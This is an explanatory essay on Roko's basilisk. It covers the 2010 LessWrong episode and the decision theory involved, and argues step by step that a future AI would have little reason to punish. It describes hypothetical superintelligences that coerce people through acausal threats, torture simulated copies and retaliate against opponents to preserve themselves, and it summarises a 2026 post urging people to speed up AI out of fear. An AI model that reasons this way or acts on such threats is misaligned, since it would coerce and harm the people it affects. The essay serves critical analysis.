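# Should the threat of punishment by a future AI change what we do now?

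## Where the question comes from and the decision theory it needs

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Suppose that people one day build an artificial superintelligence, and it punishes everyone who knew it could exist but did not help create it. According to the argument, anyone who foresees this has a reason to help now, even though the AI does not exist yet and cannot send a message back in time. A user called Roko posted the idea on the web forum LessWrong in July 2010. It became known as a basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because if the argument is right, just hearing it puts a person at risk.

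The argument depends on a disputed part of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between acts. People ordinarily choose by weighing what their acts will bring about. In acausal reasoning, an agent considers how its choice is correlated with, or logically linked to, what others do, even though its act has no physical effect on them. Whether this is ever a sensible way to choose was an open question long before Roko used it in 2010, and it remains open whatever one thinks of his argument.

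### What Roko posted

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, founded the forum LessWrong, which had close ties to the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The institute hoped to ensure that the first superintelligence would be benign. Roko was an intern there at the time, according to *Roko's basilisk*, a long account of the episode on RationalWiki, a wiki critical of the forum. His post followed one from the day before about how committed donors could give everything to the cause without feeling guilty about neglecting the people close to them. The cause was reducing existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

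The original post is gone from the forum, but LessWrong reprinted its central paragraph on a wiki page opened in October 2015. Roko imagined that a "positive singularity", meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence that turns out well, produces a single superintelligent AI (a "singleton"). He wrote that this AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks but gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to an act that one may later have no reason to perform. The prospect of punishment would push donors to give more, which would make the good outcome more likely.

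Strangely, the AI in this story is supposed to be a good one. Roko assumed that its goal would be "coherent extrapolated volition", or CEV, Yudkowsky's name for a hypothetical way of giving an AI humane aims. The AI would work out what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected further, and would act on those wishes where they agree, rather than on the wishes people have today. The point was to leave room for moral progress. Nobody has turned the idea into a working specification. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) called it a candidate for a first-best solution and warned that such solutions may be very hard to implement.

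Roko expected such an AI to be cruel because of the number of lives at stake. As RationalWiki explains his reasoning, about 150,000 people die every day and a benevolent superintelligence could save many of them, so a threat that made it arrive even a day sooner would do a great deal of good. The AI would threaten only people who understood the stakes. Those who had ignored the subject would enjoy the new world, while the less generous half of those who had tried to help might find it "a living hell". Roko added that people who took this possibility into account would be even more likely to be targeted. He called this unjust and thought it was the kind of injustice that utilitarian reasoning produces.

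Roko meant the scenario as an objection to building the AI, though many retellings have him urging his readers to pay for it. In the comments he wrote that it was a reason to replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers", and LessWrong sums up his conclusion as a warning never to build a powerful AI that optimises for humanity's extrapolated values in a utilitarian way. Readers who accept that such an AI would punish its lukewarm supporters may decide to obey it if they take its arrival for granted, or to design something else if they think the design is still up to us.

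Still, the usual retelling has some basis. The post also offered worried donors a cheap way to comply. Roko relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. He proposed that donors buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to donate any winnings. Some version of each donor would win and pay, and that would count as keeping their side of the bargain. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure". The underlying idea was not wholly his. According to RationalWiki, people at the institute were already discussing something like it, and Stuart Armstrong, another forum writer, had described "acausal blackmail" in a post that March.

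### The ban, and how many people believed the argument

Yudkowsky replied in the thread, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He wrote that nobody should think in enough detail about superintelligences considering blackmail, because only such thinking could give the superintelligences a motive to carry it out. Within four hours he had deleted the post and the discussion under it. He wrote in a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers"; Roko had mentioned one person at the institute who had nightmares about the idea. The ban on the subject lasted a little over five years, until October 2015. It was already looser in 2014, when the webcomic *xkcd* made a joke about the basilisk and forum users discussed it freely in a thread titled *xkcd on the AI box experiment*.

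Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko, and that it had never occurred to him that an AI guided by CEV would torture anybody. He had deleted the post because some unknown variant of the argument might work and readers had nothing to gain from seeing it. He was treating it as a possible information hazard, meaning true information whose spread can cause harm or enable someone to cause it. RationalWiki quotes him calling the removal "a huge mistake". In 2014 he also gave reasons to think the threat fails, mainly that an AI that already exists gains nothing by carrying it out.

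This explanation only partly fits the 2010 comment. He said then that one of the ban's two purposes was to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on their threats, which he would not have written if he thought all such threats were empty. He probably rejected Roko's scenario, took the wider class of acausal threats seriously enough to be careful, and doubted that anyone on the forum knew enough about a future AI to be vulnerable to such a threat.

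*Slate* reported in 2014 that at least some LessWrong members believed all the premises the basilisk depends on, and other outlets repeated the claim. According to LessWrong, none of these outlets cited any evidence beyond the moderation, and commenters in 2010 had mostly rejected the argument. LessWrong has an interest in saying so, but RationalWiki, which has the opposite interest, also describes the deleted discussions as generally full of counterarguments. It adds that some commenters were upset because they thought reading the post had made their punishment more likely. Gwern, a long-standing forum user, said, "Only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously."

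In a 2016 survey of the forum's current and former users, 142 of the 1,606 people who answered the question (8.8 percent) said that they had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, and another 189 said that they had but that they worry about everything. RationalWiki takes this as a sign of continuing concern, but the question was whether people had *ever* felt any anxiety, and people can be anxious about an argument without believing it. On whether Roko's argument was correct, 75 people said yes (about 5 percent of those who answered), 1,055 said no, and 339 said that it was correct but that its conclusions did not apply, for other reasons. The respondents selected themselves and some may have been joking, so 5 percent is a rough figure, though it does suggest that acceptance was rare but not zero.

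Roko was among those who were badly upset. He left the site, deleted what he had written there, and said months later that he wished he had never learned about these ideas. He put the probability involved at about 1 in 500.

### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists use expected utility to weigh a 1-in-500 risk against the burden of avoiding it. They multiply the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, then add the results. A $1 ticket with a 1 percent chance of paying $50 has an expected payout of 50 cents, so someone who values every dollar equally should not buy it. Utility need not be money, but in the small examples that follow, one dollar can represent one unit of utility.

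The recipe leaves open which probability goes with which act. In most choices the answer makes no difference. The standard case where it does is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb. A predictor with an excellent record puts two boxes in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor has already forecast your choice and filled the boxes. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both.

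Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it would cause. Nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box. Let *q* be your probability that it contains the million. Taking only that box is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by how good it would be to learn that you had done it. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. If you learn that you took only the opaque box, there is a 99 percent chance that the million is inside, so your expected payoff is $990,000. If you learn that you took both, there is a 99 percent chance that you get $1,000 and a 1 percent chance that you get $1,001,000, so your expected payoff is $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box.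 With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 percent.

"Logical decision theory" is an umbrella term for a newer family of theories: Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, Wei Dai's later updateless decision theory, and functional decision theory. On these views, you should choose as if you were settling the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. If the predictor made its forecast by modelling how you think, your procedure shaped the forecast before the boxes were filled. If the procedure's output is "one box", the model's output is "one box" too. So a logical decision theorist, like an evidential one, leaves the $1,000 behind, but for a different reason and only if the forecast depends on how she decides. If the predictor instead relied on a trait that merely tends to accompany one-boxing, such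 as a person's home town, she would take both boxes, while an evidential decision theorist with no other information would still take one.

People who take both boxes usually grant that one-boxers go home richer. They reply that the game rewards a certain kind of person, and that the reward has already been given or withheld by the time you sit down. Measuring Shadows' *Newcomb's Paradox* (2012), a post on a personal blog, says the way to win would have been to spend years writing in favour of one-boxing, to fool the predictor, and then to take both boxes. If the predictor cannot be fooled, the post continues, your act is already decided and it makes no sense to talk of a choice. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, has an answer to that last step. He grants that it is mysterious how your free will could influence a simulation of you, but finds it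 no more mysterious than how your free will influences your own brain. This seems right, though it does not settle which boxes to take. If predictability ruled out choice, it would also do so in ordinary life, whenever our friends can guess what we will do.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Newcomb's problem involves an unusual predictor, but the same disagreement appears in the prisoner's dilemma, a game for two players who choose without communicating. In LessWrong's version, each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing.

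Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of you, in the same situation and with the same thoughts. If you are a causal decision theorist, you start from some probability *q* that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth 10*q* dollars and defecting is worth 15*q* + (1 − *q*), a difference of 4*q* + 1. Defecting therefore looks between $1 and $5 better, whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way, so you both defect and get $1 each.

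An evidential decision theorist rules out the two outcomes in which she and her copy choose differently, because her own choice is conclusive evidence of her copy's. She gets $10 if she cooperates and $1 if she defects, so she cooperates. A logical decision theorist also cooperates, because she regards the copies as one computation running in two places, so in choosing its output she chooses both moves.

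Exact copies are rare, so we need to know how similar the other player must be for cooperation to be the better choice. Suppose the other player makes the same move as you with probability *r*, whichever move you make. By evidential reasoning, cooperating is worth 10*r* and defecting is worth 15 − 14*r*, so cooperating is better when *r* is above 62.5 percent. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld has argued that, in a very large universe, we can cooperate in this way with beings in distant parts of it if we care about what happens there.

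Logical decision theorists require more than a high *r*. Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, two players who are not copies cooperate only if both use the theory, each knows that the other does, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. Two programs that can read each other's code might meet this condition, but two strangers who happen to behave alike do not.

### Where the evidential and logical theories part

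The evidential and the logical theorist make the same choice in both problems, but they choose differently in a case from Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978), usually called Solomon's problem. King Solomon wants another man's wife. He knows that kings with an ignoble bearing tend to commit this sort of injustice and also tend to face revolts, but that their bearing, not their injustice, causes the revolts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking her is worth 1 to him and a revolt is worth −10, and that 90 percent of kings who commit such injustices face revolts, compared with 10 percent of those who refrain.

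Under evidential decision theory, taking her is worth 1 − 9 = −8 and refraining is worth −1, so Solomon should refrain. But refraining only spares him the bad news about his bearing, without improving it. A causal decision theorist treats the chance of revolt as the same either way and concludes that, on his own selfish terms, Solomon should take her. A logical decision theorist agrees, because the rebels are neither running nor predicting Solomon's decision procedure. Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that a king who feels the temptation already has the bad news about himself, and that acting on the temptation adds little further evidence.

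The overview *So You Want to Save the World* cites Newcomb's problem and Solomon's problem as signs that neither the causal nor the evidential theory is ideal, and mentions Yudkowsky's timeless theory as an apparently better one. That theory was far from finished when Roko drew on it. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper left the formal statement of the algorithm for later, and according to LessWrong, the updateless theory is not fully formalised either. The intuitive rule, that an agent's choice settles the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, is easy to apply to exact copies. But there is no agreed way to tell when two quite different minds are running "the same" procedure, and Roko's scenario involves a human and a superintelligence.

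### Precommitment

A causal decision theorist can get the million in Newcomb's problem if she learns of the game before the predictor makes its forecast. She can bind herself to take one box, for instance by signing a contract with a heavy penalty for taking both, and this causes the predictor to fill the box. If the predictor is perfect, the contract raises her expected winnings from $1,000 to $1 million, so she should be willing to pay almost $999,000 for it. After the forecast, the contract is worthless to her because it can no longer affect what is in the box.

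Logical decision theorists don't need the contract. Updateless decision theory makes this explicit. The agent chooses the best overall policy, a rule for what to do given each thing she might observe, and follows it even when a particular act looks bad at the time.

According to LessWrong, an agent that can commit itself to keeping a promise against its short-term interest can commit itself to a costly threat in the same way. Suppose a man demands $100 from you and threatens otherwise to do $500 of damage, at a cost to himself of $50. If you refuse, he gains nothing by carrying out the threat, so a causal decision theorist in his position would walk away. But if he has bound himself beforehand to carry it out, and you can see that he has, you must choose between losing $100 and losing $500.

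The man in this example commits himself first, and his victim sees him do it. Roko's singleton "may have precommitted", but it cannot have done so in this way, because it comes into existence only after the donors have decided. For its commitment to matter, the donors would have to work out for themselves what policy such an AI would follow. They would be in the predictor's position in Newcomb's problem, and the AI would be the player whose choice they are trying to predict.

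## The argument for complying, premise by premise

People who reject Roko's basilisk reject different premises, so it helps to see them all. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a post on Freethought Blogs, counts at least four premises that are nearly unique to LessWrong. The version below has six premises, and many people outside that forum would accept some of them. The "punisher" is the AI in the thought experiment, and "complying" means doing what it supposedly demands, such as giving money or work to bring it into existence sooner.

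1. People are likely enough to build a superintelligence one day.
2. It would want to have existed sooner.
3. It would punish people who knew that it might exist and did not help.
4. The punishment can reach you.
5. Your choice now bears on whether it punishes you.
6. The harm you can expect to avoid by helping outweighs the cost of helping.
7. So you should help.

The argument requires a superintelligence to be likely enough, not certain, and the worse the punishment would be, the lower the probability can be. The premise that the AI would wish it had existed sooner is also fairly easy to accept. Roko was thinking of the lives that a benevolent AI could have saved, but an AI with almost any goal could have done more to achieve it by starting earlier, and could have done nothing if people had never built it.

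The premise that the AI would punish people is a much bigger assumption. Punishment would come too late to make the AI exist any sooner, and only people's expectation of it could have that effect. This makes it an acausal threat, which is a conditional harm meant to influence someone who can never receive a message from the threatener and can only infer the threat.

Roko's case for this step involves two agents, Alice and a later agent, Bob, who know each other's source code. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice can read the program before anyone runs it, so if she is certain that Bob will exist, she has a reason to pay. If Bob is a causal decision theorist, she can see from his code that he will not waste resources responding to a choice she has already made. But if Bob uses a logical decision theory, he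 can regard Alice's model of him as an instance of his own decision procedure, so that his choice to punish also determines what she predicts. Most critics doubt that a real AI would reason like Bob, or that a human could know it as well as Alice knows him.

The AI could punish you directly if you are still alive when it arrives. If you have died by then, it would have to make a copy of you that can suffer. For that threat to matter to you now, you would need some reason to care about the copy or to suspect that you already are one.

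The argument depends on the fifth premise because an AI that tortured everybody, or chose its victims at random, would give nobody a reason to comply. The premise is easy to overlook because a frightening enough threat seems like reason enough to act.

### How much difference complying must make

The premises lead to a simple inequality. Let *a* be the probability that the AI punishes you if you refuse, and *b* the probability that it punishes you if you comply. Let *H* be the harm and *c* the cost of complying, which you pay whether or not the AI ever arrives. Refusing has an expected utility of −*aH*, and complying has an expected utility of −*bH* − *c*. Complying is therefore better only if (*a* − *b*) × *H* is greater than *c*. If we write *d* for *a* − *b*, the difference complying makes, the condition is

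*d* × *H* > *c*.

Suppose that complying costs $1,000, or 10³ units of utility, and that the punishment is as bad as losing 10¹⁵ units. Then *d* must exceed 10³ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses the same figure in a story about an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. A man tells the AI that he controls the universe and will eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it gives him a tiny amount of resources. According to the paper, the AI would give in even if the probability that the threat is credible were only 10⁻¹². Here that probability equals the difference that giving in makes to the probability of eradication, provided the man spares the paperclips once he has the resources. With the basilisk, the two can differ greatly, as three invented cases show.

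| Chance of punishment if you refuse | Chance of punishment if you comply | *d* | *d* × *H* | Better choice when *c* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
| 3 in a trillion | 1 in a trillion | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 2,000 | Comply |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | −10⁻⁶ | −10⁹ | Refuse, even if complying is free |

The person in the top row should be terrified, and may have a very good reason to stop anyone from building the AI, but has no reason to send it money. The person in the middle row is almost completely safe but, by this arithmetic, ought to pay. We can't tell from Roko's estimate of 1 in 500 whether he had reason to pay unless we also know what the probability would have been if he had given all his money away.

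Moderate doubts about the premises do not defeat the argument. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that people build a superintelligence, a 10 percent chance that it wants to have existed sooner, a 10 percent chance that an AI with that wish punishes the unhelpful, a 10 percent chance that the punishment reaches you, and a 10 percent chance that complying would have spared you. Then *d* is 0.5 × 0.1⁴, or 5 in 100,000. Multiplied by *H*, that is 50 billion units, compared with the 1,000 you lose by complying. To bring *d* down to one in a trillion, where the two are equal, you would have to cut each 10 percent to about 1 in 840.

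Finding each step a bit unlikely is therefore not enough to resist the argument. A critic can argue that some step is nearly impossible, that complying makes punishment no less likely or even more likely, or that tiny probabilities of enormous harms should not determine what we do.

The blog post *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* (2025) derives a similar inequality in fewer steps. Let *p* be the probability that the AI will exist, *R* the reward for those who helped and *P* the punishment for those who did not. Helping is worth *pR* − *c* and not helping is worth −*pP*, so helping is better if *p*(*R* + *P*) > *c*. Using *p* in place of *d* is valid only if the AI is certain to reward every helper and punish everyone else, which is most of what the critics dispute. The post also gives *p* the same value whether or not you help, which is odd in an argument for helping. If helping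 does make the AI more likely to exist, it also increases any risk that the AI will punish its helpers.

### What each decision theory counts as a difference

A causal decision theorist asks how much complying would lower her chance of punishment, holding fixed whatever her act cannot affect. The basilisk can still threaten her because the AI comes after her, so what she does now can affect how it treats her, for instance by leaving a record of a donation. If something convinces her that the AI will punish everyone without such a record, *d* is positive for her and she may have to comply. She is protected if the AI reasons as she does, because the third premise then fails.

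An evidential decision theorist compares the chance of punishment given that she refused with the chance given that she complied, whether or not her act affects the punishment. Suppose the AI ignores donations and punishes people it judges to have been cold-hearted. Such people seldom donate, so it ends up punishing 1 in 1,000 refusers and 1 in 10,000 donors. On those figures alone, her *d* is 0.0009, while a causal decision theorist's is zero. This is Solomon's problem again, and someone who already knows how cold-hearted she is has the same defence. Correlations can also count against donating. Her giving in is some evidence that people like her give in, and so that an AI would find it worthwhile to threaten them.

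For a logical decision theorist, *d* compares two possible outputs of her decision procedure, both in her own choice and in the AI's prediction of that choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives the example of Fiona, who has received a blackmail letter. She compares a hypothetical in which her procedure responds to such letters by paying with one in which it refuses. If she were the kind of agent who pays, she would be a tempting target and would tend to lose on balance, whereas a blackmailer who foresees that she will refuse leaves her alone. So Fiona would refuse even after receiving the letter.

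Suppose that the blackmailer never errs and always carries out his threat against someone who refuses. For a causal decision theorist holding the letter, *d* is 1, because refusing brings the harm and paying prevents it. For Fiona, *d* is zero, because the blackmailer sends no letter to someone he knows will refuse, and someone he knows will pay avoids the harm by paying. Being a payer therefore only adds the cost of the payment. Fiona's *d* is zero only if the blackmailer chooses his targets by predicting what they will do. If an AI punished refusers whatever it predicted, her *d* would be positive too.

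### Benevolent, misaligned and merely expected punishers

Complying with Roko's benevolent punisher meant giving to a cause that most of his readers already thought worthwhile, and if the AI arrived sooner, everyone else would benefit.

Later versions often drop the assumption that the AI is benevolent. In an April 2026 defence of the argument, the LessWrong user Horosphere replaces Roko's AI with one whose only goal is to maximise some quantity, which it can do only if it exists. Such an AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers would not endorse, so its cruelty is no longer puzzling. But in this version, complying hastens the arrival of something dreadful. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* notes that people would have to be "remarkably selfish" to ignore what this does to everyone else.

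We can add this to the inequality. Suppose your help raises the probability that the AI arrives by *e*, and that on arrival it would inflict the same harm *H* on *N* other people. If you care about them as much as about yourself, complying is better only if *dH* > *eNH* + *c*, or *d* > *eN* + *c*/*H*. If *e* is one in a billion and *N* is a million, *d* must exceed about 1 in 1,000, rather than one in a trillion as before. Making the punishment worse no longer helps the argument much, because it increases the harm to the other victims in the same proportion. The misaligned version is therefore far weaker than it first looks for an impartial person, though a selfish person can ignore the harm to others.

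In a third, purely social version, people build the AI because they expect others to build it and don't want to be punished for not helping. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* describes the result as self-reinforcing: the more people think the AI is inevitable, the more of them help, and the more likely it becomes. With no reward, a punishment of 1 million and a cost of 1,000, the post's inequality makes helping worthwhile only if *p* is above 1 in 1,000. If hardly anyone is building the AI, *p* might be 1 in 10,000, so each person does best to stay out, which keeps *p* low. If many people are building it, *p* might be 1 in 100, so each does best to join in, which keeps *p* high.

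This version relies only on ordinary causation, and nobody has to work out what a superintelligence would think about the past. People who would all rather not build the AI can also solve the problem by agreeing not to. The argument is weakest on the punishment, because frightened builders could leave it out of the design. Each builder therefore needs some reason to expect that the others will include it. The post gives no such reason, and no evidence that anyone has actually reasoned this way.

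### Rewards, revenge and old records

Several other ideas resemble the basilisk but work differently, including a promised reward. The blog post's inequality adds the reward *R* to the punishment *P*, so a reward of 500 and a punishment of 500 give the same incentive as a punishment of 1,000. But a person who declines a reward is no worse off than if the AI had never thought about her, while a threat makes her worse off for refusing. This difference matters to anyone who wants to accept good offers and ignore threats as a policy. It doesn't make the reward more credible, though, because an AI that already exists has no more obvious need to reward past help than to punish its absence.

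An AI might also punish people who failed to help it simply because it values their suffering. We would then need no theory about incentives to explain why it carries out the punishment, but we would also lose Roko's reason for expecting the punishment, which was that the threat would be useful. The argument would depend on how likely people are to build an AI with that value, which decision theory doesn't help us estimate. If the AI were hostile to everybody, we would have no reason to comply, because complying wouldn't protect us.

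The last of these ideas is ordinary retaliation. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* tries to make the argument more realistic by imagining an AI in 2040 that searches historical records for who supported its creation and who did not. It would punish people as a kind of retrospective justice, with no influence running backwards in time. According to the post, many existing systems, especially military ones, are already designed to preserve themselves and neutralise threats.

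Records would explain how the AI knows whom to punish, but not why it would punish them. Self-preservation gives it a reason to stop people who threaten it now, and perhaps to punish former opponents to deter current ones, as a new regime might. Neither reason extends very naturally to someone who read a forum post in 2010 and didn't donate. If the worry is this kind of retaliation, *d* may be noticeable for people who actively fight the AI, but it is probably close to zero for people who merely fail to donate.

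### The April 2026 defence

Horosphere's post, *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans*, begins by noting that LessWrong users mostly agree that acausal extortion does not work on humans but disagree about why. Horosphere considers none of their reasons a "knock-down" argument. The post is meant for readers who have already thought about the basilisk so much that they no longer trust that ignoring it will protect them. Horosphere asks those who have successfully precommitted against such threats not to read on.

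The AI in the post reasons, roughly, that some humans will think the same thought it is thinking. If they realise that thinking it leads the AI to search for and torture people who did not try to make it more likely to exist, more of them will try, and the AI will exist in a larger share of possible worlds. It might find its victims by scanning the internet for people who had considered the idea and defied it. It might also simulate roughly average human minds thinking the same thoughts, or whole classes of people and even aliens in a similar position.

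Horosphere spends much of the post replying to objections. Yudkowsky had said that no human knows enough about a future AI for the threat to work. Horosphere replies that most of the AI's mind has no bearing on whether it would punish, and that the short argument for punishing contains everything that decision depends on. Horosphere answers the objection that torture wastes resources by saying that the AI could confine it to a small, randomly chosen share of universes. If many possible AIs make conflicting demands, Horosphere says, they could coordinate, since acausal reasoning is supposed to make that possible. Horosphere also argues that the basilisk differs from a stranger with a wild story because it could arise on this planet within a few decades.

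Horosphere takes most seriously the idea that superintelligences might all follow norms against this sort of extortion, because every mind would be better off if the others followed them. The post calls this a comforting thought, but adds that such norms may cover only minds able to take part in the bargaining, and so may exclude us, much as our norms exclude animals. It concludes that a rational person who is already entangled would choose to speed up AI progress, and that someone who had given the basilisk a probability of 0.1 percent and ignored it would come to regret that.

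The 0.1 percent is a probability that the basilisk exists, not *d*. In an earlier discussion, Horosphere did argue that *d* is positive, because an AI that punishes people for refusing seems more likely than one that punishes them for obeying. That argument is relevant but weak, and the 2026 post relies more on the burden of proof. Because the stakes are so lopsided, Horosphere wants the other side to show that the AI will *not* torture anyone, so the replies to objections only have to show that it might. But showing that it might does not establish how probable punishment is, or whether complying would make it less likely.

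Horosphere also concedes in the post that, under logical decision theory, if the AI can think the argument through and discard it, then the human who found it sound was mistaken. So the short argument has to contain everything relevant to the AI's actual decision, and Horosphere does not show that it does.

The post was poorly received on the forum. One commenter had trouble following the claims and asked whether the basilisk was blackmailing any specific people. Horosphere replied that some people are trying to appease it whether or not it exists, and that one could regard the post itself as such an attempt. Another commenter objected that Horosphere was focusing on the utility in "expected utility" and neglecting the expectation, since even extreme suffering has to be likely enough to matter. This commenter suggested writing, at least in rough code, an agent that concludes that an AI can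 blackmail it acausally, and then checking its reasoning line by line. Horosphere had not tried to work through specified possible worlds in this way, partly because no single world would settle the matter and partly for fear of becoming "more deeply entangled". The suggestion was still good, because whoever wrote the code would have to state why the agent expects the AI to spare it if it complies.

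## Would a future AI have a reason to carry out the punishment?

The simplest objection to Roko's basilisk is that punishing people once the AI exists would use resources and could not make the AI arrive sooner.

### A threat with nothing left to gain

We can model this as a game with two stages. A donor first either helps or refuses. The AI sees what she did and then either punishes her or leaves her alone. Suppose helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1 unit and raises the AI's by 10, because the AI arrives sooner. Punishing her lowers the AI's payoff by 1 unit and hers by 100.

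| Donor's move | AI's move | Donor's payoff | AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Leaves her alone | −1 | 10 |
| Helps | Punishes her | −101 | 9 |
| Refuses | Leaves her alone | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses | Punishes her | −100 | −1 |

Game theorists solve such a game backwards. If the donor has refused, the AI gets 0 by leaving her alone and −1 by punishing her, so it leaves her alone. She can work this out in advance, so she refuses, expecting 0 rather than the −1 she would get by helping. The AI would be much better off if she believed it would punish her, because she would then help and it would get its 10 units without punishing anybody. But she has no reason to believe the threat, which economists would call not credible because the AI would drop it when the time came.

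Even a superintelligence that could punish people with very little effort would do better to leave the donor alone if punishing her lowered its payoff by just a millionth of a unit. It would be indifferent only if punishing her didn't lower its payoff at all, and then these payoffs don't determine what it does.

The economist Reinhard Selten applied this reasoning to a repeated threat in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A chain has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain earns 5 if the rival stays out. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, which earns each of them 2, or start a price war, which earns them both nothing. In the last town there is nobody left to scare off, so the chain shares the market. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the 19th town would not deter the 20th rival, and the chain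 has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Yet fighting the first few rivals seems an obvious way to scare off the rest, and Selten admitted that he would fight in the chain's place even though he accepted the logic against it.

Other economists later showed that this instinct can be sound. If the rivals suspect even slightly that the chain enjoys price wars, fighting early on to maintain that suspicion can be profitable. This doesn't help the basilisk much, because it is like a chain that has already reached its last town. The donors it wanted to influence have all made their choices. It might still want a fearsome reputation among people alive at the time, but it could get one by punishing those who oppose it then.

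In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people on an island who cannot deceive each other about their intentions. One of them makes himself a "threat-fulfiller", who does what he has threatened even when it is worse for him. By threatening to set off a bomb that could destroy the island, he forces the other to work for him. Becoming a threat-fulfiller was in his interest, but Parfit denied that this would make it rational for him to set off the bomb. In Parfit's view, it can be rational to make yourself into someone who will later act irrationally.

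Logical decision theorists disagree with Parfit here, because they think it is rational to follow the best policy even at a moment when doing so leaves the agent worse off. If they are right, solving the game backwards gives the wrong answer for some agents.

### Why Bob might punish Alice anyway

Roko's example of Alice and Bob is meant to describe such an agent. In it, Alice can read Bob's program before anyone runs it. Suppose that Alice is the donor in the table and Bob is the AI. A program that punishes people who refuse to help earns Bob 10 units, because Alice helps and he never has to punish her, while one that leaves everyone alone earns him nothing. If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he will therefore choose the program that punishes.

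It is easy to assume that any theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem would also recommend this. That isn't so, as we can see from the way MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, set out the three main theories. They write *D* for the agent's act, *D̃* for the rule that produces the act, *U* for utility, and *Obs* for what the agent has observed. The theories then maximise different quantities:

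- Causal decision theory: E[*U* | do(*D* = *d*), *Obs*], the expected utility if something set the act to *d* from outside, given what the agent has observed.
- Evidential decision theory: E[*U* | *D* = *d*, *Obs*], the expected utility given the news that the act is *d*, together with what the agent has observed.
- Functional decision theory: E[*U* | do(*D̃* = *d̃*)], the expected utility if something set the whole rule to *d̃*.

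The last formula leaves out the agent's observations. MacDermott and colleagues call this "updatelessness" and illustrate it with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if it predicts that you would take just that box after seeing what both contain. If the million is there, a causal decision theorist takes both boxes. So does an evidential one, because she can already see the money and her choice gives her no new evidence about it. A functional decision theorist leaves the $1,000 because the predictor put the million there in response to her rule for choosing.

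After Alice has refused, Bob is in much the same position. He can see that she left him nothing. If he is a causal decision theorist, he leaves her alone. If he is an evidential decision theorist, he does the same, because he already knows what she did and punishing her would give him no evidence that she had acted differently. He punishes her only if he sets aside what he has seen and asks which rule would have been best from the start. An AI could therefore accept a good deal of acausal reasoning, and cooperate with copies of itself, without having any reason to carry out a threat that had already failed.

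### Knowledge and bluffing

Alice is vulnerable because she has read Bob's program. A real donor would have to guess. Let *x* be the probability that she helps if the AI's true policy is to punish refusers, and *y* the probability that she helps if it is bluffing. Let *G* be what her help is worth to the AI and *k* what it costs to punish her. Punishing in earnest is worth *xG* − (1 − *x*)*k* to the AI. Bluffing is worth *yG*. So it has a reason to adopt the real threat only if

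(*x* − *y*) × *G* > (1 − *x*) × *k*.

Alice always helps if Bob is a punisher and never helps if he isn't, so *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. With the payoffs in the table, the left side is 10 and the right side is 0. In a population of donors who have heard of the basilisk but know nothing about the AI's program, perhaps 20 percent are frightened enough to help. They are just as frightened if the AI is bluffing, so *x* and *y* are both 0.2. The AI gets 2 units per donor if it bluffs, but only 1.2 if it punishes the other 80 percent.

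In deciding whether to punish, the AI has to consider how far people's behaviour depends on what it will really do, rather than how many of them give in. If they would behave the same way whether or not it punishes anyone, it does best to be feared without using resources on punishment.

Yudkowsky made this point informally in 2014, in a statement that a LessWrong moderator reproduces and endorses in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*. Yudkowsky starts with the objection that the AI has nothing to gain, but grants that it is not decisive. He says that anyone who thinks two rational players can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma has implicitly challenged that objection too. His main argument is that, under his own theory, two players have to know a lot about each other to cooperate even when both are trying to, and a blackmailing AI is not trying to make its threat honest. It would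 most like you to believe the threat without using any resources to carry it out, just as a player who plans to defect wants the other player to cooperate.

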